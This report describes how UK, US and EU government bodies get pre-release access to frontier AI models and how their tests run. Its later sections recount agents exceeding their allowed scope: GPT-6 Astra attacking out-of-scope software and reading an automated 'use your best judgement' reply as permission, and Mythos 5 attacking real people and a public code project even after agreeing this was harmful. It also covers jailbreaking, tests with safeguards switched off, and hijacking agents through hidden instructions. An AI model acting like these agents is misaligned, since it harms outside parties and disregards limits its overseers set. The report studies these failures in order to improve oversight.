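# Voluntary and legally required access for government AI testers before a model is released

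## The government bodies that test AI models, and three legal bases for access

Several governments employ scientists to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models before public release. Britain and the United States each set up a body for this work in November 2023, and the European Union followed in early 2024. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a private company keeps on computers it owns or rents, so all these bodies need the company to give them access. For most governments, the company is also foreign. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models and are outside British jurisdiction.

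A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a question about chemistry, so nobody can work out its risks from its intended use, as they might with a single-purpose product. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, so a testing body that had access last year needs it again for the next model.

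Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists among its research questions how far AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, how well safety features prevent misuse, and whether a system could copy itself or evade human control. Testers also study these questions in released models, but the results are more useful before release. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and once copies have spread, no one can reliably recall them. Even when a developer keeps the weights private, testing before release gives it a chance to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

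### Testing and approval

The British and American AI testing bodies examine models but, unlike regulators, cannot forbid their release. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides whether to fix something, wait, or go ahead. By contrast, a medicines regulator examines trial results and then grants or withholds the licence needed to sell the drug.

A House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concerned a case of this kind. UK AISI had tested two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before the American developer Anthropic launched them. One peer said that the testers had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed the testing but did not comment on the alleged findings. Nobody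 in the debate said whether Anthropic had fixed any of the flaws before launch, so the exchange is weak evidence that the company ignored a warning. It is much stronger evidence that the decision to release was Anthropic's. The minister described the British government's role as advising companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

Ministers have had several chances to name a British power to stop a release. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that UK AISI judged a serious risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, cited UK AISI's partnership with the developers and laws for particular sectors, such as the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep a risky supplier out of public contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither would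 stop a company from releasing a model to everyone else. In October 2026, Narayan urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026), but a developer that disagreed with him about the risks could still have gone ahead.

The Commons committee would keep testing separate from regulation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would have the power to delay or prohibit deployment.

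### The testing bodies

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and, unlike a regulator, has no separate legal existence. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) states that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, has access agreements with the major frontier developers, and employs over 100 technical staff.

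Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from a September 2026 presidential order for federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This report uses the name CAISI throughout because most of the documents about the body's testing date from when it had that name.

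The centre has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce, under every name it has had, and it takes direction from the commerce secretary. Investing News Network called the 2025 change a sharp departure in outlook, whereas FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the body's primary role to be more or less the same. FedScoop seems to have been closer to the truth on access to models, since the centre went on making voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include testing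 for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task with no obvious place in a safety institute.

The American body has a much smaller budget than the British one. The Associated Press (2026) puts the American allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. That ratio is roughly consistent with UK AISI's own funding figure of £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The gap may widen, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. The number of years this money covers was not given, so it cannot simply be added to the annual figure.

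The ratio between the two budgets does not measure how much testing each country does. Part of the British money goes to research and grants to outside scientists, while evaluators from elsewhere in the American government may join CAISI's tests, presumably at their own agencies' expense. The published tallies are also hard to compare, because DSIT counts models and NIST counts evaluations, and a testing body can evaluate one model several times. The budgets do suggest that money is not what gives a testing body its access, since the British institute is better funded but its government has no authority over most of the companies it tests.

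The EU's AI Office both tests models and has some of the powers of a regulator, because it helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office in early 2024 within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology.

According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations similar to UK AISI, often with British help. An international network, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, brings such bodies together to develop common measurement methods.

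### Three legal bases for access

The most common basis for access is a voluntary agreement. The developer and the testing body sign a memorandum or research contract that sets the terms on which the developer shares models. The developer may lawfully decline to sign, hold back a particular model, or end the arrangement, without being fined or having to delay a release. It loses the testers' advice and perhaps some goodwill with the government.

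All of UK AISI's access to unreleased models is voluntary. The institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, which the Commons committee lists as one of ten gaps in the British framework. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister announced no new powers and replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

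That position has since begun to shift. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, with sanctions for those that do not comply. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and notes that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would have to follow. A power to investigate incidents would be of little use to testers who want access to an unreleased model. A month after the amendment was tabled, the committee still found that access before release depended on developers'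 cooperation.

A scheme can also be legally voluntary even though the government behind it has ways to penalize refusal. The American review of 2026, under Executive Order 14409, is an example. The government uses a classified test of cyber ability to designate certain models for review, and the developer may legally decline. It is uncertain what would happen to a developer that declined, and a cautious company will not want to take the risk, because the same government controls exports and is a large customer for software.

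In the Lords debate of June 2026, one peer said that the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen. The minister confirmed that both models were by then unavailable worldwide. Another peer understood that the Americans had used existing legislation to act on security flaws in the model. On that account, the order was not a punishment for refusing a test, but companies that saw it happen are likely to take the next voluntary request more seriously. Pressure this strong is available mainly to a developer's home government, meaning that of the country where the company is based and whose orders it must obey. If Britain copied the American scheme, it could not expect the same deference from a company in California.

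The remaining basis is a statutory right, where a law entitles a public body to demand access and penalizes refusal. The EU's AI Act does this for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a covered developer that refuses. The developer can still contest the demand in court, pay the fine, or keep the model out of that market. A government that badly wants the model for its own economy may hesitate to push a company towards withholding it. A right to examine a model is separate from a power to stop its release. The Commons committee lists the lack of each as a separate gap, and a legislature could grant either one without the other.

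### What "stable" means

To be a sound basis for oversight, an arrangement must provide stable access, meaning access that continues even when it harms the developer or the developer's home government objects. Access can harm the developer by delaying a launch, producing an embarrassing finding or exposing a trade secret. The home government may object because, for instance, it wants to see a powerful model before any foreign official does.

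By this standard, the number of models tested so far proves little. UK AISI's tally of more than 30 shows only that voluntary access works when the developer is willing and the US government does not object. Cases in which one of them did object are more informative. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But if the reports are right, the arrangement failed the second half of the definition, even though the interruption was short, because access resumed only once the developers' home government had changed its mind. Announcing that the tests were under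 way again, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

How long access lasts and how deep it goes are separate matters. A voluntary agreement may give officials far more access while it lasts than a law that could guarantee them a brief, shallow look at every new model for decades. For example, according to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the models can do when they don't refuse.

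## What a voluntary access agreement contains and how a test proceeds

Governments are more willing to announce access agreements than to publish them. CAISI has announced agreements with five developers without releasing the texts, so outsiders depend on press releases, a set of slides and remarks by spokespeople. The British government has published three memoranda of understanding with developers, but only one contains a promise of access to models. A memorandum of understanding states what two parties intend to do together and usually has no legal force.

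### The American agreements

The first two American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda non-binding. NIST's announcement does not use that term, but nothing in it suggests that either company took on a legal duty.

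Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March 2026 give the fullest official account of what CAISI gets under a memorandum. CAISI has privileged access to models before and after deployment. It shares its results with the developer in confidence, to improve the model's safeguards and CAISI's test methods. The developer waives its terms of service so that testers may attack the model. The number of agreements is unclear, because the entry "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (GSA is the federal government's purchasing agency) could mean three developers or three partners in total. If it means three developers, one of them had signed without a public announcement.

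On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Like those of 2024, the agreements provide for testing before and after release. They also support testing in classified environments. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations in the same announcement, so these were presumably done under the older terms.

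Outsiders cannot tell which terms the renegotiation changed, but the announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 NIST discussed safety risks and working with the British institute, while in 2026 it discussed national security and international competition and did not mention Britain. The omission probably means little, because the slides from March 2026 still listed UK AISI as a CAISI partner. Microsoft also announced new agreements with both testing bodies on 5 May, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

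*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department had taken its version of the announcement offline. The link later led to CAISI's own website, and the department did not immediately explain the removal. NIST's version stayed online, so the public lost little information. The public lacks more important information, because the administration disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor any controls that it might impose after a bad test result (*US to evaluate upcoming models*).

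### The British memoranda

DSIT published its memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, one with OpenAI in July and one with Google DeepMind in December. Testing takes up a small part of each. The rest covers areas such as public services, data centres and scientific research, where the government hopes to benefit from the companies' products or investment.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue Anthropic's research collaboration with UK AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser, saying that cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, for example through a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither memorandum commits the company to handing over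 a model or sets an end date.

Google DeepMind went further in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), under which it is to provide UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. But the parties did not define "priority", and the sentence does not mention unreleased models. Google DeepMind could therefore argue that it had met this commitment if it gave the institute generous use of each model from launch day onwards. The American memoranda of 2024 are better on this point, at least as NIST describes them, because they expressly cover the period before release.

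Documents other than these three probably govern testing. MeriTalk reported that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, about eight months before Anthropic signed the published memorandum. Google DeepMind had also been working with the institute on model testing before it signed. In all three texts, the parties state that the memorandum does not prejudice any binding agreements made elsewhere. DSIT has said that UK AISI has access agreements with the major developers, and those presumably contain the detailed terms. DSIT has not published them alongside the memoranda, so it is unknown how much notice a developer gives, what confidentiality rules apply and how either side may end the arrangement.

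Research partnerships are separate from access agreements, although companies and governments often announce the two together. On the day DSIT published its memorandum with Google DeepMind, UK AISI announced a second one of its own with the company. AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications, and joint research, initially on monitoring chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer) and on AI's effect on economic activity. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, likewise describe the focus as foundational research. A partnership of this kind could continue for years after a company stopped sharing unreleased models, because much of the work could use released ones.

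CAISI also keeps its research contracts separate from its access memoranda. The contracts improve its tests but do not give it access to models. According to NIST, CAISI has research and data agreements with outside organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, which can give it private benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and a private one is useful because developers cannot train their models on the answers.

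### From notice to publication

No published agreement sets out the steps of a test, but official descriptions and company statements are enough to reconstruct the general sequence.

A test begins when the developer tells the testing body that a model is coming. The developer has almost complete control over this step because only it knows what it is training and when it hopes to launch. Under the American memoranda of 2024, it presumably also makes the first judgment about whether a model is "major" and "new", terms that NIST did not define when it announced the memoranda. Those terms could be read to include or exclude a large update to an existing model, or a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

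The two sides then agree on how the testers may use the model and who may see it. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into giving answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Testers need a waiver of these terms because jailbreaking is a large part of their job, and a tester who tried it from an ordinary account might lose the account. The developer also decides whether to supply a reduced-safeguard model, which is a version with its refusals or filters weakened or removed.

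Security arrangements depend on what the testers want to ask. An expert on nuclear weapons may need classified information to write a realistic test, and nobody is allowed to enter such information into a company's ordinary service. This is presumably why the American agreements support classified testing. But according to NIST, CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so another agency probably leads the classified ones. NIST has not explained whose computers run the model during a classified test. This matters to developers because they no longer have sole control of a model's weights once a copy is on a government machine.

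Once these terms are in place, the developer opens access. The testing window runs from the testers' first use of the model until its release, so the developer decides when it starts and ends. The developer can also close access early as long as the model runs on the developer's computers.

Testers have the most control over the evaluations. CAISI runs automated tests of software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning, and it coordinates other agencies' assessments of what a model can do in cyber, chemical and biological work. It also studies the security of AI agents, models that can take actions such as reading email and editing files. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. To study these attacks, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

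CAISI has an automated system for finding weaknesses based on evolutionary search, in which a program tries many attacks, keeps the more successful ones, varies them and tries again. The system measures how much of this effort it takes to break a given model. NIST gives a good reason for this approach: security benchmarks often make a model look more robust than it is against an attacker who adapts.

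CAISI shares the American testing with other agencies through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members include the National Security Agency (NSA). By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The members develop tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which they attack a system as an adversary would. The subjects include nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

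*US to evaluate upcoming models* says the TRAINS taskforce itself evaluates the companies' models. NIST, the better authority here, says CAISI conducts the evaluations, while experts from other agencies may join in and give feedback through TRAINS. This arrangement makes sense because a national laboratory knows far more than CAISI about nuclear weapons, but a developer will find it easier to deal with one government office than with ten.

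Testers also answer to their own superiors. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Axios had noted in May that an earlier director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, reportedly lost the post after four days. These reports suggest that a developer dealing with CAISI is also dealing indirectly with the president's staff, though neither is evidence that anyone altered a test.

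After the evaluations, the testers share their findings with the developer. NIST calls this sharing confidential, but people outside the developer and CAISI also see the results. One stated goal of TRAINS is to distribute findings to partners in the American national security community for use in their own missions. The NSA's mission includes electronic espionage, so a finding that a model is good at breaking into computers might interest it for reasons other than safety.

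Governments can also share test findings with each other. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum that the British and American governments signed in 2024 on developing tests together and sharing information. Under that memorandum, UK AISI shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute two months before Anthropic had its own agreement with the institute. An agreement between governments can therefore give a testing body information about a model it has no agreement to test, but not a right to access the model itself, because the developer is not a party.

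The developer then decides what to change and when to release. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, the agency reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each described concrete security fixes made after work by CAISI and UK AISI (NIST, 2025). The companies chose which fixes to write about, though, so their posts cannot show how many findings they did not act on.

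Publication, if it happens, is the last step. The public learned the details of those security fixes from the companies' own blog posts, and NIST referred readers to them. When CAISI publishes its own assessment, the subject is often a Chinese model. It has published on DeepSeek's models and on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with its weights open to download. CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, so it owes the developer no confidentiality. CAISI may also be publishing these assessments because the AI Action Plan directed NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models as appropriate, so the pattern doesn't show that American developers can veto publication.

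UK AISI publishes some results that involve closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In one comparison of cyber capabilities, it found that recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such a post-release comparison is less awkward for a company than a list of flaws that testers found a week before launch. The British government says little about the more awkward findings. For example, the minister has not commented on the alleged flaws in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without seeing the access agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether a contract required this silence or the minister chose it.

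### What the agreements leave out

A testing body that wanted dependable access would ask for a duty to submit every model, a minimum testing window, a right to delay release and a penalty for leaving the agreement. None of these terms appears in the three British memoranda or in NIST's descriptions of the American agreements. The British evidence is firm for the memoranda because DSIT published their full texts, but the separate access agreements could contain more. The American evidence is weaker because a press release may omit routine clauses, though NIST would have had good reason to mention a right to delay release.

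Google DeepMind's promise to UK AISI comes closest to a duty to submit every model, since it covers "its frontier models" without a stated exception. The memorandum does not define a frontier model, so the company can still decide which of its products qualify. The 2024 American memoranda cover only major new models.

The published texts contain even less about timing. None gives a number of days or a looser commitment, such as enough time to complete the tests. A developer could therefore hand over a model two days before launch without breaking any published term, and the testers would have to choose which questions to drop.

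The British and American bodies have no legal power to stop a release, but a company could promise by contract to wait until the testers had finished, or until it had fixed a serious flaw. No company makes such a promise in the published texts. One may have done so privately, but it would be unusual for neither the company nor the testing body to mention it.

The British memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding, so a company can withdraw without financial penalty. The 36-month period in Google DeepMind's memorandum is a statement of intent. The memorandum has no termination clause, so the company has not promised any notice before withdrawing. DSIT also gave up one possible source of pressure by agreeing that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in competitions for government contracts.

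Any binding terms in the unpublished agreements may well restrict the testers more than the developers. A company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased product without an enforceable promise of secrecy, and it has much less reason to accept an enforceable duty to keep handing products over. The published British texts also do not cover what happens if a developer's home government asks it to stop. The White House made such a request in September 2026, which it later reversed according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI could have complied without breaking any term of their published memoranda. Google DeepMind could have argued that it, too, had kept its promise of priority access, because the request concerned only models before release and the promise does not mention those.

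## How time and depth of access limit what testers can find

A company that has signed an access agreement can still largely control how much access testers get. It may open a model for two days or two months, and allow ten attempts at a task or several hundred. It decides whether testers can switch off the safeguards, whether they see the model's reasoning or only its answers, and whether they test the version that customers will use. Readers can learn little from a statement that testers found no dangerous behaviour unless they know how much time and access the testers had.

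### From questions and answers to full access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for deeper access, and it sorts access by what an auditor can see and do. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it answers, and the freedom to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access covers the model's training data, source code, development methods and the developer's own test results.

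The argument against relying on black-box access starts with the fact that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they will miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. They also cannot study the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a question about a toxin, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and an attacker would need to defeat whichever one caused the refusal. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. White-box testers can calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it briefly on new examples, to find out whether safety training has removed a harmful ability or only hidden it.

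*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views black-box access more favorably, as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a model produces concrete evidence about how that system behaves, the same test works on models of any design, and the risks are smaller than with stronger access. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, since black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open the harder question of when an auditor needs more access.

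Government testing does not fit neatly into these categories. Testers who receive a reduced-safeguard model may still see only inputs and outputs, but they can compare it with the protected version to learn what the filters contribute. Some also see the model's chain of thought. UK AISI had both kinds of access in some of its 2026 work, more than Casper and colleagues found in the outside audits publicly known in January 2024.

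There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. It argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. It also warns against overvaluing access before release, because developers concede that many evaluations are harmless stand-ins for the real task. Scores can change with the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task.

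Developers have good reasons to keep access shallow. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can steal the model or have their copy stolen, and training records contain trade secrets. RUSI adds that companies are wary of giving access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. Google objected more broadly in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. To prevent leaks, they propose letting testers run any computation they like on a model without being able to copy it, backed by secure rooms and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. This would protect weights better than trade secrets, because testers who have read how a company trained its model keep that knowledge after the test ends.

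### Two tests of attacking ability and restraint

The most detailed public results come from Britain. CAISI has published mostly joint work with UK AISI and assessments of Chinese models. UK AISI lists joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, published in late 2024. In July 2026, the two bodies jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

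In April 2026 UK AISI reported on its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

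Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the score of 3 in 10 applies only to attempts of that length. The institute has since found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Using more tokens also takes longer, so a short testing period will tend to make a model look weaker than it is.

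What testers find also depends on which version of a model they test. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported a month later that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. By itself this is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in 2 of 10 attempts. The difference between this and Mythos Preview's results could also be due to chance, so it does not show that GPT-5.5 was worse.

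UK AISI did not say whether its April test runs came before or after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Either way, the test preceded any use by the wider public, because Anthropic was withholding the model from general release.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release to see whether it would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with the filters against cyber misuse switched off, Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other systems. It often asked for permission first, received an automated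 reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at launch on 3 September, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. In the other test, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to misbehave.

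Both results can be right, because OpenAI's tasks came from its own coding work, where serious flags were very rare, whereas UK AISI drew on its knowledge of earlier incidents. Thirty tasks picked at random from OpenAI's set would have had only about a 2% chance of including one of Astra's 34 flags. Knowing where models had failed before helped the testers far more than extra runs would have, which supports the "outside-the-box" access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

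### The July 2026 runs and their follow-up

UK AISI's best-known finding about unrequested attacks came from a July 2026 exercise meant to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. The testers ran seven models a total of 122 times. They had turned on internet access so the agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* states that between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Its investigation found no real-world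 harm from the actions.

These tests took place after Mythos 5 was deployed. Anthropic had launched the model in June, and by July a limited group of approved organisations was using it. UK AISI had also tested the model before the launch, but it wrote that the extent and severity of the July behaviour were beyond what it had anticipated.

Flaws in the test explain some of the misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The testers had not specifically told the agents to keep away from outsiders on the internet, although the prompt did identify the networks in scope and named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

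The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was surprised the agents had no network restrictions, but not at all surprised by what they then did. His criticism is fair about the internet connection, though UK AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems and none tried to break out. The episode gives developers a new objection to sharing models with reduced safeguards, since they may reasonably ask how testers will contain them. UK AISI has promised tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

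On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published their follow-up work. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task from a particular point in the July transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Every replay started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks people in general.

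UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then proceed. The researchers found in its raw chain of thought that it wrongly concluded its targets were simulated. Testers limited to the model's final answers would have seen the model contradict itself but not this reasoning. The work also appeared almost three months after the incident, a long time for a company to hold back a finished product.

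### How many runs are enough

The July figures illustrate how easily a small test can miss a behaviour. Suppose a model takes an unsanctioned action in 8.2% of its runs (10 divided by 122), so each run has a 91.8% chance of being clean. If the runs are independent, a tester with ten runs has a 42.5% chance (0.918^10) of missing the behaviour. With 30 runs, that chance falls to about 8%.

The same calculation can be reversed to show how common unsanctioned actions could still be when a tester sees none in 30 runs. The usual upper limit is the rate at which 30 clean runs would occur only 5% of the time, which is 9.5%. The tester therefore cannot rule out a behaviour that occurs in nearly one run in ten. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

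All this assumes that every run carries the same risk, that no run affects another, and that the testers notice the behaviour when it happens. The first two assumptions fail for the July data. One agent left public messages and material that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent. The 122 runs also pool seven models on two networks, and the models behaved very differently. Since both of Sol's actions came from one run, the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. Separating the two models changes the answer a good deal:

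| Assumed rate | Chance of missing it in 10 runs | Chance of missing it in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All models: 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 42.5% | 7.7% |
| Mythos 5: 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 75% | 42% |

Ten runs would probably have been enough to catch Mythos 5 taking an unsanctioned action, while even 30 could easily have missed one by Sol. Sol's rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single run. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. If those runs were split equally, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The July runs therefore don't show that those five models are safe.

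Showing that a model has an ability takes much less testing than showing that it lacks one. UK AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A set-up error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. Even so, a single success would have shown that a model could solve the network under those conditions.

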